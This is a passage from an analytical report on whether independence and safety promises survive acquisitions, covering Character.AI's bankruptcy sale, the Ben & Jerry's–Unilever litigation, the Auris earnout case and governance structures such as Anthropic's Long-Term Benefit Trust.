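On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced the last and by far the largest change. Under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November, with a daily limit of two hours until then. They could still use other features, such as making stories with characters, and the company would introduce age checks. It said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat affects teenagers, even when content filters work perfectly. The Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from Character.AI and six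 other companies in September, and the day before the announcement two senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors.

Management deserves some credit, since no court or regulator had ordered Character.AI to give up these users. But it acted three years after launch, when several families were already suing, and a new owner could drop the change because it was an internal policy.

### The bankruptcy sale

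Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and said it would look for a buyer. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a company can keep operating while a court supervises the sale of its assets, whereas the 2024 deal did not need court approval.

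Two days later, 40 attorneys general asked for protections for children and other users in any sale. They were concerned that the limits on under-18s were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft sale contract included none of the states' nine conditions.

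The first bidder for the chatbot platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company incorporated on 13 November, which offered $10 million. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge approved the opening bidder only on condition that the company reveal the name. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). The contract's promises about users' privacy would end when the sale closed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The buyer would receive the data at that point, so the promises would give the people in the chat logs little protection.

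The chats are unusually sensitive. Garcia (2025) warned the Senate Judiciary Committee about chatbots with a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". The platform held the private conversations of more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale.

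Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. Together, the two bids equal about 2% of the company's valuation in the Google deal. Lawsuits and losses explain part of the drop in value, but the drop also suggests that Google had paid mostly for the company's people.

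In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that no under-18 accounts or associated data would go to the buyer. This was a gain for the attorneys general, but it won't protect children who gave a false age unless the company has identified them. The buyer also said it was committed to maintaining Character.AI's safety and privacy standards. The judge could make this public commitment enforceable by including it in the order approving the sale. The court scheduled its hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026.

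## Ben & Jerry's and Unilever: an independence clause taken to court

The sale of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's to the consumer-goods group Unilever in 2000 is probably the best test so far of a written independence promise. The contract was public and gave an independent board detailed powers, and the two sides have fought over it in court since 2022. DeepMind's terms are secret, and no court appears to have read them.

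Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to campaign on subjects such as military spending and gay rights. Unilever offered $43.60 a share, which valued the deal at $326 million (Unilever, 2000). The *Agreement and Plan of Merger* (2000) was an exhibit to a public filing. The independent directors and the company's charitable foundation later sued over the agreement. Their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (Ben & Jerry's Foundation, 2026) quotes Ronald Soiefer, then a senior lawyer at Unilever, who said the deal was different because the board would be permanent and Unilever couldn't "run out the clock."

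### What the contract said

Cohen (2022), in *Declaration of Ben Cohen*, gave a court the full text as amended in July 2000. The buyer was Conopco, Unilever's American subsidiary. Section 6.14 divided control of Ben & Jerry's between Conopco and the Ben & Jerry's board:

- **Seats.** The board had eleven members. Seven were independent "Class I" directors, who would choose their own successors. An outside firm, Meadowbrook Lane, chose two and Unilever chose one. The chief executive had the last seat.
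- **Removal.** Unilever had to remove a director if most of that director's class asked in writing, and "shall not otherwise remove" an independent one.
- **Social mission.** The board had "primary responsibility for preserving and enhancing" the aims of the company's historical social mission.
- **Brand.** The board could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark, if a majority reasonably thought this would damage the brand's essential integrity.
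- **Everything else.** Unilever had primary responsibility for finance and operations, and for anything the contract didn't give to the board.
- **The chief executive.** Unilever would hire, pay and dismiss the chief executive after consulting a committee of the board in good faith.

The company also had to give at least $1.1 million a year to charity, adjusted for inflation and sales. After ten years, Unilever could end the payments if it no longer found the foundation's work reasonably acceptable.

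These remits overlap in almost every area where a dispute was likely. For example, selling a foreign business is a financial decision, but licensing the trademark to a foreign company concerns brand integrity. The board's explicit veto covers actions by the chief executive, and the contract doesn't clearly extend it to actions by Unilever. A veto is also of little use to directors who want the company to make a statement, because the owner can just refuse. Those directors would have to rely on the vaguer clause about the social mission.

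The mission statement doesn't settle such arguments either. The company's articles described a "progressive, nonpartisan" mission focused on children, families and the environment, which an owner could cite when objecting to a post about a president. But they also committed the company to seeking nonviolent ways to achieve peace and justice, which a director could cite when calling for a ceasefire.

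The contract was much more precise about who could sue. Individual directors could enforce the rules on appointing and removing directors. Two named directors, Jeffrey Furman and Henry Morgan, could jointly enforce some promises about staff, the company's presence in Vermont and a fund for socially minded businesses, and Conopco would pay their reasonable legal fees. Only the parties to the contract could enforce the clauses on the social mission, the brand and the chief executive, and the party opposite Unilever was Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever was about to own.

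Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it violated the agreement. The directors, Furman and Morgan, did have that right, but it didn't cover the clauses that mattered most to the social mission. Few people seem to have noticed this at the time.

### Two decades of private arguments

The arrangement worked reasonably well for about twenty years. According to the directors' brief, the board prevented the closure of a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards excluding genetically modified ingredients. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, are very critical of the board, but they agree that it and Unilever settled their conflicts privately in this period.

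These decisions were mostly about products and factories. They cost Unilever some money, but they also supported a brand whose customers were paying partly for its principles. The board and Unilever both had an interest in protecting the brand, and neither needed a judge to define the limits of its authority.

### The West Bank and the sale of the Israeli business

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. It planned to do this by not renewing the licence of Avi Zinger, whose company made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Fried and Reiter write that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, went ahead over Unilever's objections, while the directors say Unilever supported the decision at first.

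In response, several American states sold their Unilever securities, customers organised boycotts, and Zinger and a group of investors sued. Fried and Reiter calculate that Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value during the dispute, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. Some of that loss came from investors' dislike of Unilever's failed attempt to buy GSK's consumer health business in early 2022. But Unilever was right that a decision about one brand could hurt the whole group.

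In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to Zinger, with permanent rights to the brand name in Hebrew and Arabic. Fortune (2022) reported that the Ben & Jerry's board voted 5–2 to sue, with the two Unilever appointees opposed. Unilever said it had the right to make the deal and that the deal had already closed.

The directors asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the sale until the court decided the case. Judge Andrew Carter refused on 22 August because Ben & Jerry's had failed to show it would "suffer irreparable harm", according to Just Food. The parties had agreed in the 2000 contract that a breach would cause irreparable damage and that they were entitled to injunctions, but the judge still wanted evidence of harm. Legal Insurrection (2022), a conservative blog that followed the court papers, reports that he asked whether Unilever was about to sell Zinger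 the English-language trademark too, and that Unilever's lawyers assured him it wasn't.

The board said in September that it would keep fighting (The Forward, *Ben & Jerry's makes a final attempt at blocking Unilever's sale*, 2022), but it settled in December. The settlement ensured that sales would continue across Israel and the West Bank, according to JTA's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott*.

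The directors therefore failed to stop the sale they had sued over, and no judge decided whether Unilever had breached the contract. But by their account, Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority and to make decisions affecting the mission or the brand only with the board's approval. It also promised at least $25 million: $5 million to organisations that Mittal would choose and, in a later amendment, $2 million a year for at least ten years to Canaan Fair Trade, which buys from Palestinian farmers.

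### Gaza, Trump and the chief executive

The dispute resumed about a year later. In December 2023 the board and the company's managers proposed a statement calling for a permanent and immediate ceasefire in Gaza. The directors say Unilever threatened to dismantle the board and sue them individually if they published it, then blocked three more statements about Gaza in the next six months. They also say it rejected some of the recipients Mittal chose for the settlement money, including Human Rights Watch. They sued again in November 2024.

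Unilever's position was hard to defend. Its chief executive, Hein Schumacher, had said that Unilever wasn't taking a stance on the war but that the Ben & Jerry's board "sometimes" gave its views, according to Fortune (2024). Unilever had lost American investors over one position on the conflict and was losing sales over another in Muslim-majority countries such as Indonesia, where people were angry at Western companies. It understandably wanted to keep its brands out of the subject, but the contract didn't clearly give it the right to do so.

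In January 2025 the board and managers drafted a post for Donald Trump's inauguration about the minimum wage, healthcare, abortion and climate change. The directors say that Peter ter Kulve, who ran Unilever's ice-cream business, blocked the post because it mentioned Trump. Fortune (2025) reported that Unilever said it would keep trying to find common ground with the board.

The dispute then moved to the chief executive, Dave Stever, who had worked at Ben & Jerry's for over thirty years. The directors allege that in 2024 ter Kulve told him, "You need to fix your board", and threatened to fire him if the board didn't change. In March 2025 Unilever told the board it intended to replace Stever within days. The directors argue that a four-day deadline, with few documents to examine, wasn't good-faith consultation. Unilever denied censoring the company and said Stever had resigned voluntarily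 (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*).

Even if the directors are right about Stever, the clause only entitled them to be consulted, and Unilever could still have dismissed him afterwards. This was a serious weakness in the contract, because the board needed the chief executive to carry out its decisions while Unilever controlled his job. The directors say Stever's performance review criticised him for giving in to the board too often.

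The second lawsuit achieved less than the first. It gave the directors publicity and put their allegations on the public record, but Unilever kept the statements off Ben & Jerry's channels, and Stever left. Waiting for a trial would also make a ceasefire statement much less useful.

### Greenfield's resignation and the new owner

Greenfield resigned in September 2025, after 47 years, in protest at what he saw as the company's loss of independence. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) cites his departure as evidence that the new owner was breaking its promises. The contract had given the founders a role in choosing the chief executive only while they sat on the board. Neither still did, so Greenfield had no formal power, though he could embarrass the company by leaving.

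Unilever announced in March 2024 that it would separate its ice-cream business (van den Hoek, 2025, *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*). The Magnum Ice Cream Company became a separate company on 6 December 2025, with Ben & Jerry's as one of its brands. The 2000 contract binds successors, and Magnum had told investors that the separation would not change how Ben & Jerry's was governed.

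Within about a week, Magnum introduced new rules for the board. Nobody who had served more than nine years could be re-elected, and the company asked every director to reaffirm the code of business integrity, according to its statement on Barchart. Mittal, who had joined in 2008, lost her seat at once. Two others, Jennifer Henderson and Daryn Dodson, were to leave by the end of the year.

The directors had also nominated Chris Miller, who had led the company's activism. By their account, Magnum's chief executive called the appointment "excellent news", and Magnum refused it days later under the amended by-laws. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight board members had gone by 23 January 2026, and that the remaining two had links to Magnum or Unilever.

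Magnum has a respectable argument for the rules themselves. A nine-year limit on directors' service is ordinary in British corporate governance, because directors who stay longer tend to become less independent. The 2000 contract also required directors to follow Unilever's code of conduct. Magnum says the directors became ineligible rather than being removed, and that it amended the by-laws lawfully.

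The directors answer that this was removal under another name. The contract has no term limit, and most of the people who lost their seats had served for less than nine years. The directors cite an 1879 New York case in which the court said a company can't use its by-laws to take away a right it has already granted by contract. Their reading seems better, because under the contract the people entitled to enforce the rules on directors had to sign any amendment to those rules. Magnum could avoid asking for their signatures only by changing a different document.

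### The ruling of August 2026

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the independent directors and the foundation could not sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. According to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026), he said the clauses giving the board authority were "in tension" with those limiting the directors' power to sue. But the contract listed the board's powers exhaustively, and they "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's."

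Castel did not decide whether Unilever had censored anyone. The directors had argued that Unilever's interpretation would make their rights illusory, since Unilever would be policing itself. That is a fair description of the result, because Ben & Jerry's could enforce the clauses on its social mission, but its owner decided whether it would sue. Castel granted Magnum's request to drop Ben & Jerry's from the case.

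Two kinds of claim survived. The directors can challenge the new eligibility rules, and they can sue in their own names over money they say Unilever owes under the 2022 settlement, including $2.5 million for Ben & Jerry's. Unilever and Magnum accepted that the payment claims could proceed for now. This outcome fits the wording of the agreements fairly closely, since the 2000 contract had allowed individuals to defend their board seats and the directors had signed the 2022 settlement themselves.

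Magnum also replaced Unilever as the main defendant. The directors had objected that Unilever would escape responsibility for what it did before the separation. Magnum said the ruling showed that the former directors had no right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, which it described as thriving.

### A new board and the end of the foundation

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors. ESG Post's *Ben & Jerry's appoints three independent directors to strengthen social mission governance* (2026) names them as Nora Benavidez, a civil rights lawyer; Michael McAfee, who runs the research institute PolicyLink; and Eva Schulte, who runs an environmental charity. They joined Michiel Kruyt and the chief executive, Jochanan Senf, on a board of five, according to ESG Dive.

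The new directors' backgrounds suggest that they could disagree with Magnum, and they have a majority. But the 2000 contract let independent directors choose their successors so that none of them would owe a seat to the owner, and the company found the new directors through a recruitment agency. In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), the company's spokesperson says the appointments gave it the right governance under the merger agreement, while Cohen says the company made them improperly. The contract assumes that some independent directors will always be in office to nominate the next ones, and it has no obvious procedure for appointing new ones once they have all gone.

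The foundation, which had received more than $68 million over 24 years, lost its funding in the same period. Unilever audited it in April 2025 and reported conflicts of interest and weak financial controls, according to Alfred's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will shut down amid legal dispute* (2026). The foundation says that the audit found no wrongdoing and that Unilever has refused to show it the report. A court let the foundation join the directors' lawsuit in March 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). In July, after the company had evicted the foundation's three employees, the foundation said it would close at the end of the year.

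In Harvey (2026), *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, Magnum said it was firmly committed to funding the foundation, but in August it said it planned to replace the foundation entirely. Magnum's position is stronger on funding than on the board seats, because the contract made funding after the first ten years depend on the owner's reasonable approval. It also let the company withhold money if a trustee disparaged it, which is hard for trustees to avoid while their foundation is suing the company.

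Mittal sued Unilever for defamation in March 2026, alleging that it had threatened to accuse her publicly of financial misconduct unless she left, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026). In September Magnum called her "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Cohen has largely given up on the courts. He told Fortune (2026) that an opponent with unlimited money for lawyers has to be fought "in the court of public opinion", and he wants Magnum to sell Ben & Jerry's to investors who share its mission. Magnum says the brand is still a "bold voice for social justice", according to The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (2026).

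### Whether the guardians did too much

Fried and Reiter think the arrangement itself was a mistake. They call the independent directors "self-appointed mission guardians", people who can override investors and answer to nobody. The usual worry is that such guardians give in to commercial pressure, but Fried and Reiter add that they may also do too much and hurt both investors and their own cause. Before 2021 Zinger needed Ben & Jerry's consent to renew his licence, and afterwards he had permanent rights. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper covers, but the facts about the licence support the argument.

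They apply this lesson to AI. In their view, OpenAI's board made a similar mistake when it fired Sam Altman in 2023, and Anthropic was wise to let a large majority of its stockholders remove its guardians.

Ben & Jerry's history after 2021 fits their theory less well. They describe its directors as fully insulated from investors, but Unilever sold the Israeli business without the directors' consent, and Magnum then emptied the board. Guardians with a clear right to block the sale might have achieved what they wanted, at a higher cost to Unilever. So the case can support giving guardians less power or more, depending on how much one values the mission. It is stronger evidence against giving them broad responsibilities while leaving the owner in control of the lawsuits.

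### The clause compared with DeepMind's terms

| | Ben & Jerry's, 2000 | DeepMind, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Full text in a public filing | Text secret; Google never published the ethics board's membership |
| Board appointments | Independent directors chose their successors | No published rule for choosing or replacing members |
| Power to sue | Directors could defend their seats; only the company could enforce the mission | Unknown; one source said the agreement had solid legal backing |
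| Division of authority | Board responsible for mission and brand, Unilever for finance and operations | Ethics board to control any AGI, Google everything else, with a ban on military use |

Ben & Jerry's had the better contract in most respects. Its board had work to do from the first day, so it kept meeting, and its directors had chosen their own successors for two decades before the owner intervened. DeepMind's ethics board reportedly had complete control over a technology that didn't exist, and it met once. The Ben & Jerry's contract was also public, so journalists could compare Magnum's conduct with the text, whereas Google's critics have to rely on what Hassabis and a few anonymous people remember.

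DeepMind's division of authority was simpler than Ben & Jerry's, at least on paper. If the ethics board really had sole control of AGI, Google couldn't have overruled it by calling AGI a financial matter. But somebody would still have had to decide when a system counted as AGI. The Ben & Jerry's clause covered an ice cream brand that stayed separate from Unilever's others, so its scope was always clear. Google mixed DeepMind's work into Gemini, which would have made it harder to tell what the ethics board controlled.

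For anyone drafting a new agreement, the most useful part of the comparison is who has the power to sue. If DeepMind's founders signed the Review Agreement in their own names, they may have had a stronger right to sue than the Ben & Jerry's directors did. If only DeepMind signed it, the founders were in the position Castel described, with Google deciding whether DeepMind would sue Google.

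## Who can enforce an independence promise

The Ben & Jerry's directors lost most of their case because the court found they had no right to sue. Even founders of a lab who have that right can find it hard to use, because a sale changes who controls each side of a promise and what each side can still lose.

### What happens to a promise at closing

Until a deal closes, founders can refuse to sell if the buyer goes back on a promise. Afterwards they have nothing left to withhold, and they may be working for the company they would have to sue. If only the lab signed the contract with the buyer, the buyer now controls both parties to it.

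People outside the deal can rarely enforce an independence promise, because courts normally hear contract claims only from the parties. English law makes an exception under the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999. An outsider can enforce a term if the contract identifies them, by name or description, and either expressly gives them that right or includes the term to benefit them. American courts have a similar rule. But lawyers routinely exclude these rights from commercial contracts, because buyers don't want outsiders suing them. A founder could ask the buyer to keep these rights for certain people, such as the outside members of an ethics board. Once those members told the buyer they accepted the term, the companies normally couldn't change it without the members' consent.

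Even a claimant with standing may win very little. Courts usually remedy a broken contract with money, and they base the amount on how much worse off the breach left the claimant. A founder who received the full price in cash loses nothing financially if the buyer later sells the lab's models to an army. English judges have occasionally gone further. George Blake, a British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union, published a book that broke the promise of secrecy he had made when he joined. In *Attorney General v Blake* (2000), the House of Lords let the government take his royalties even though it hadn't lost any money. But the Lords meant this for exceptional cases, so a founder would be unwise to rely on it.

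An injunction avoids the problem of measuring a loss. But the claimant has to learn of the breach in time and persuade a judge that money wouldn't be an adequate substitute. A parent company can sign a contract and hand over a model before anyone who might object hears about it.

### The sellers of Auris Health

Sellers do much better when the buyer still owes them money. In February 2019 the healthcare company Johnson & Johnson (J&J) agreed to buy Auris Health, which made surgical robots, for $3.4 billion in cash. It promised up to $2.35 billion more if the robots reached ten milestones between 2020 and 2024. A payment that depends on what happens after the deal closes is called an earnout.

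The contract required J&J to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the milestones, measured against its usual treatment of its own priority devices. According to Holmes, Halper and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract*, J&J instead set up Project Manhattan within weeks of closing. This was a contest between Auris's main robot, iPlatform, and Verb, a comparable J&J robot. iPlatform won, but J&J combined the two projects anyway and used iPlatform as a source of parts for Verb. It also stopped rewarding employees for reaching some of the milestones. In the end, J&J shelved iPlatform and paid none of the $2.35 billion.

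Auris couldn't sue, since J&J owned it. But the merger agreement had named an outside company, Fortis Advisors, to represent the former shareholders. In September 2024 Vice Chancellor Lori Will of Delaware's Court of Chancery awarded them more than $1 billion. She found that J&J had broken its promise about effort and had committed fraud over a $100 million milestone for Auris's other robot, Monarch. J&J had portrayed that milestone as nearly certain without mentioning that a patient had recently died in a study of a device the milestone depended on.

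J&J appealed, and on 12 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of the award but disagreed with Will about the first iPlatform milestone. The contract tied that milestone to a particular type of clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which had since closed that route for the robot's first use. Will had ruled that J&J should have pursued the alternative route under the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty that Delaware reads into every contract. The court held in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026) that this duty only fills gaps left by events the parties could not have anticipated, and that they could have anticipated a change of route. This reduced the award by $300 million, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Delaware Supreme Court Applies Plain Language of Merger Agreement* (2026). The final judgment was about $811 million, according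 to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Fortis.

A lab's founders could copy several features of this contract. Somebody who didn't work for J&J had the right to sue, and the former shareholders had a loss that a court could calculate. The standard of effort was also practical, because the judge could compare J&J's treatment of iPlatform with its treatment of Velys, its own orthopaedic robot, instead of deciding in the abstract how much attention a surgical robot deserves. Founders could require the buyer to test the lab's models at least as strictly as its own, or to give the lab's safety researchers the same share of computing power as a comparable team.

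Under the ruling on good faith, however, a Delaware court won't protect sellers from an event they could have foreseen, even an unlikely one. A merger between the lab and another research group is foreseeable, and so is a new generation of models that the old definition doesn't cover. The contract needs to specify what happens to the promise in both cases. English judges are at least as reluctant to add terms that the parties left out.

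The fraud ruling offers some help with promises left out of the contract. J&J had stated in the agreement that it was not relying on anything outside it, but Auris had not, so Auris's shareholders could sue over what J&J's chief executive had told them. Buyers often ask sellers to sign such a statement, which could prevent founders from suing over a spoken assurance about safety. But fraud also requires that the speaker knew what they said was false or didn't care whether it was true, so an executive who sincerely promised an ethics board and later lost interest in it has not committed fraud.

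The Auris shareholders got only money. The case ended almost seven years after the sale agreement, long after J&J had shelved the robot. Founders who enforced a safety promise this way might receive a large payment, but only after their technology had been used in a way that broke the promise. An ordinary earnout could make a lab less careful, because it pays the sellers only if the lab's products are ready by a deadline.

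### When breaking a promise starts to pay

A buyer that only has to pay damages can treat them as a business expense. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a buyer has promised not to sell a lab's models to armed forces. At closing, breaking the promise would earn the buyer $100 million a year, and this amount grows by 40% a year as the models improve. Breaking it would also cost an average of $300 million a year, for instance because there is a 20% chance each year of lawsuits and resignations that cost $1.5 billion.

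| Years since closing | Yearly gain from breaking the promise | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $300 million |
| 1 | $140 million | $300 million |
| 2 | $196 million | $300 million |
| 3 | $274 million | $300 million |
| 4 | $384 million | $300 million |

After *t* years the gain is 100 × 1.4<sup>*t*</sup> million dollars, which reaches 300 million when *t* is about 3.3. Keeping the promise therefore becomes unprofitable for the buyer in the fourth year. The buyer need not have lied, since it may have fully intended to keep the promise when doing so was profitable. On these numbers, the promise restrains the buyer only while the models are least capable, and stops doing so as they become more valuable to an army.

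A penalty tied to the lab's value can deter a breach even as the buyer's gain from it grows. Suppose the lab is worth $2 billion at closing, its value also grows by 40% a year, and the contract charges the buyer 15% of that value for each year of breach. The penalty starts at $300 million and reaches $1.15 billion after four years. It is always three times the gain, so a buyer that is sure it will have to pay would never profit from breaking the promise.

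The result depends heavily on enforcement. If the buyer thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that anyone will collect the penalty, the expected penalty is three quarters of the gain from breaking the promise. A buyer facing no other cost should then break it on the first day. If the lab's value grows by 20% a year while the gain still grows by 40%, even a penalty that is certain to be collected stops deterring the buyer in the eighth year.

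Such a clause would need an independent valuer, because a parent can make a subsidiary look less valuable by paying it little for its work. Courts also refuse to enforce some penalties. In England, the sum must not be out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept, a test the Supreme Court set in 2015. American courts generally require the sum to be a reasonable estimate of the harm. Lawyers could dispute at length how much a founder's interest in safe AI is worth.

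An outside body with a veto over military sales can block a sale whether it would earn the buyer $100 million or $384 million. But as the potential gain grows, the buyer has more reason to try to remove the veto. After four years, a buyer that could get rid of the outside body for $500 million would earn the money back in a little over a year. The people who hold a veto therefore need protection from removal and budget cuts, which DeepMind's independent directors would have.

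### Company forms and special shares

The directors of a public benefit corporation, the form that Inflection's founders chose, have a lot of freedom in practice, at least in Delaware. Fried and Reiter explain that a decision will stand if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a choice that some person of sound judgment would have approved. The public that is supposed to benefit can't sue. Only shareholders can, and in an unlisted company they need at least 2% of the shares.

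After an acquisition the buyer owns all the shares, so it is the only shareholder that could sue the directors for neglecting the mission. It can also vote to remove the mission from the charter, and the public may not find out for a long time. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation. The company gave up that status in May 2024, when it still had other investors, and the public learned of the change more than a year later from a CNBC report.

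A company limited by guarantee, the form DeepMind's founders had in mind for their walk-out, has no shares for a buyer to acquire. Glas Cymru, a large example, bought the Welsh water utility in 2001 with about £1.9 billion of bonds and still owns it. Its members hold the board to account but receive no dividends. Lenders could trust it with so much money because Welsh households pay their water bills every year. An AI lab with uncertain revenue and a growing need for computers would find it much harder to borrow. The form also doesn't prevent a licence-and-hire deal, since a large company can take the staff without buying the lab. And if the members let a buyer become the sole member, that buyer has the same control as a sole shareholder.

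A special share can give its holder a veto over all other shareholders. The news agency Reuters created one when it listed on the stock market in 1984 and gave it to a separate company, whose trustees had to protect the agency's independence and freedom from bias. No shareholder was supposed to own 15% or more. When Thomson Corporation bought Reuters in 2008, the trustees waived the limit for the Thomson family's holding company, which took a majority of the combined business and agreed to support the trustees' principles. Unlike most independence promises, the special share survived the acquisition, but the trustees had let in the kind of owner the limit was meant to keep out. How strictly a veto is used depends on the people who hold it, and they may reasonably decide that the organisation needs a wealthy owner.

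Anthropic has used special shares to protect its independence before anyone buys it. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its filing for a stock market listing, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A different share will give the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Ordinary shareholders will have the remaining 49.9%, however many shares they own (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A larger technology company therefore couldn't gain control by buying shares on the market.

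Both defences have limits. The founders' share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days, and if most of them can't agree on how to vote, its votes follow those of public shareholders. The trust's share has no expiry date. But in the charter that Fried and Reiter examined in early 2026, the trust had a right only to five days' notice of certain major transactions, whereas the nonprofit that controls OpenAI can veto a merger. Anthropic's trustees could still choose directors who would refuse to sell, but they would need to do so before receiving notice, since five days isn't long to replace a board.

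*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by the trust's legal advisers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains that the majority of stockholders needed to override the trustees grows over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, notes that only the company and certain long-standing groups of stockholders can take the trustees to court. Stockholders might well sue trustees who lose them money, but they have little reason to sue if the trustees let through a model that is profitable and unsafe.

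### Promises to a public authority

A public authority can enforce a promise without showing that it lost money. In 1981 the British government let Rupert Murdoch's company buy The Times and The Sunday Times without a full monopolies inquiry. In return, Murdoch promised to keep the two papers separate, to leave editors free to decide on news and opinion, and to get the approval of independent directors before appointing or dismissing an editor.

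The undertakings did not keep Harold Evans in his job as editor of The Times. He resigned in March 1982, after a year in the post, under pressure from Murdoch. Because he resigned, the independent directors never had to vote on dismissing him. But the directors could still delay appointments. In 2013 they at first declined to confirm the company's new editors for both papers, who spent months as acting editors.

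Murdoch's company asked the government to release it from the undertakings, arguing that the internet had transformed the newspaper business. The government relaxed them in 2019 so that the papers could share journalists, and ended them in 2022. They had lasted 41 years, and no promise to an AI lab is nearly that old. But a minister could release the company whether or not the journalists agreed, and British ministers have reasons to want good relations with large newspapers.

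The European Commission accepted a shorter and more technical promise when Google bought Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers. It approved the purchase in December 2020 after Google promised that for ten years it would not use Europeans' health data from Fitbit devices for advertising. Google has to store that data separately from its advertising data, and an independent trustee with access to Google's records and staff checks that it does. The Commission can extend the advertising commitment by up to ten years. It can also fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking such a commitment.

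DeepMind Health's broader promise about patients' records lasted about two years, and no outsider had the power to inspect Google or fine it. The Fitbit commitment is narrower, but Google has much more to lose by breaking it.

The Commission could demand the commitment only because it thought the data would strengthen Google's position in online advertising, so it could not have demanded a ban on military use. Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers attach conditions to the purchase of an AI company, but a government using the Act to protect national security is unlikely to forbid sales to its own army.

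### The threat that staff will leave

Researchers can resign even if they have no legal standing to enforce the promise. The economist J. Daniel Kim studied how often people leave after a larger company buys their start-up. His US Census Bureau records from 1990 to 2011 covered 3,700 start-up acquisitions, 230,000 workers who came with them and 1.6 million regular hires, according to his account in Recruiting News Network's *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition*.

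Kim (2024) points out in *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, the published version of the study, that acquired workers are technically new hires, and new hires of every kind tend to leave. Comparing them with the buyer's established staff would therefore have exaggerated the effect of the acquisition. Kim told Knowledge at Wharton that he instead compared them with regular hires at the same company who had nearly identical profiles. In the first year, 33% of the acquired workers left, against 12% of the regular hires, according to Somers in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here’s why*. At those rates, the buyer of a 100-person lab would lose about 21 more people in the first year than if it had recruited them one by one.

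That is a serious loss for a buyer that is mostly paying for people, so staff have some power just after a deal. But a departure in Kim's data isn't necessarily a protest. In an earlier draft, *Organizational Mismatch*, Kim (2020) attributed the gap to a lack of choice, because most acquired workers have no say in the sale and some end up at a company they would never have joined. A buyer that expects to lose a third of the staff anyway can offer retention payments and plan replacements, and it may not notice that a few left over a broken promise. The data also covers high-tech start-ups in general and ends in 2011, before the competition for AI researchers became so expensive.

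If Kim's explanation is right, licence-and-hire deals should produce fewer departures from the buyer. Each person receives a job offer and can turn it down, as a regular hire can. The people who object most strongly to the new employer never join it, so they can't threaten to leave it.

The staff's leverage fades as the buyer learns to manage without them. Other employees learn how the models work, the lab's code moves into shared systems, and people join who never heard the promise. Retention payments discourage researchers from leaving early. They have less to lose by leaving after the last payment, but by then their departure may also do the company less harm.

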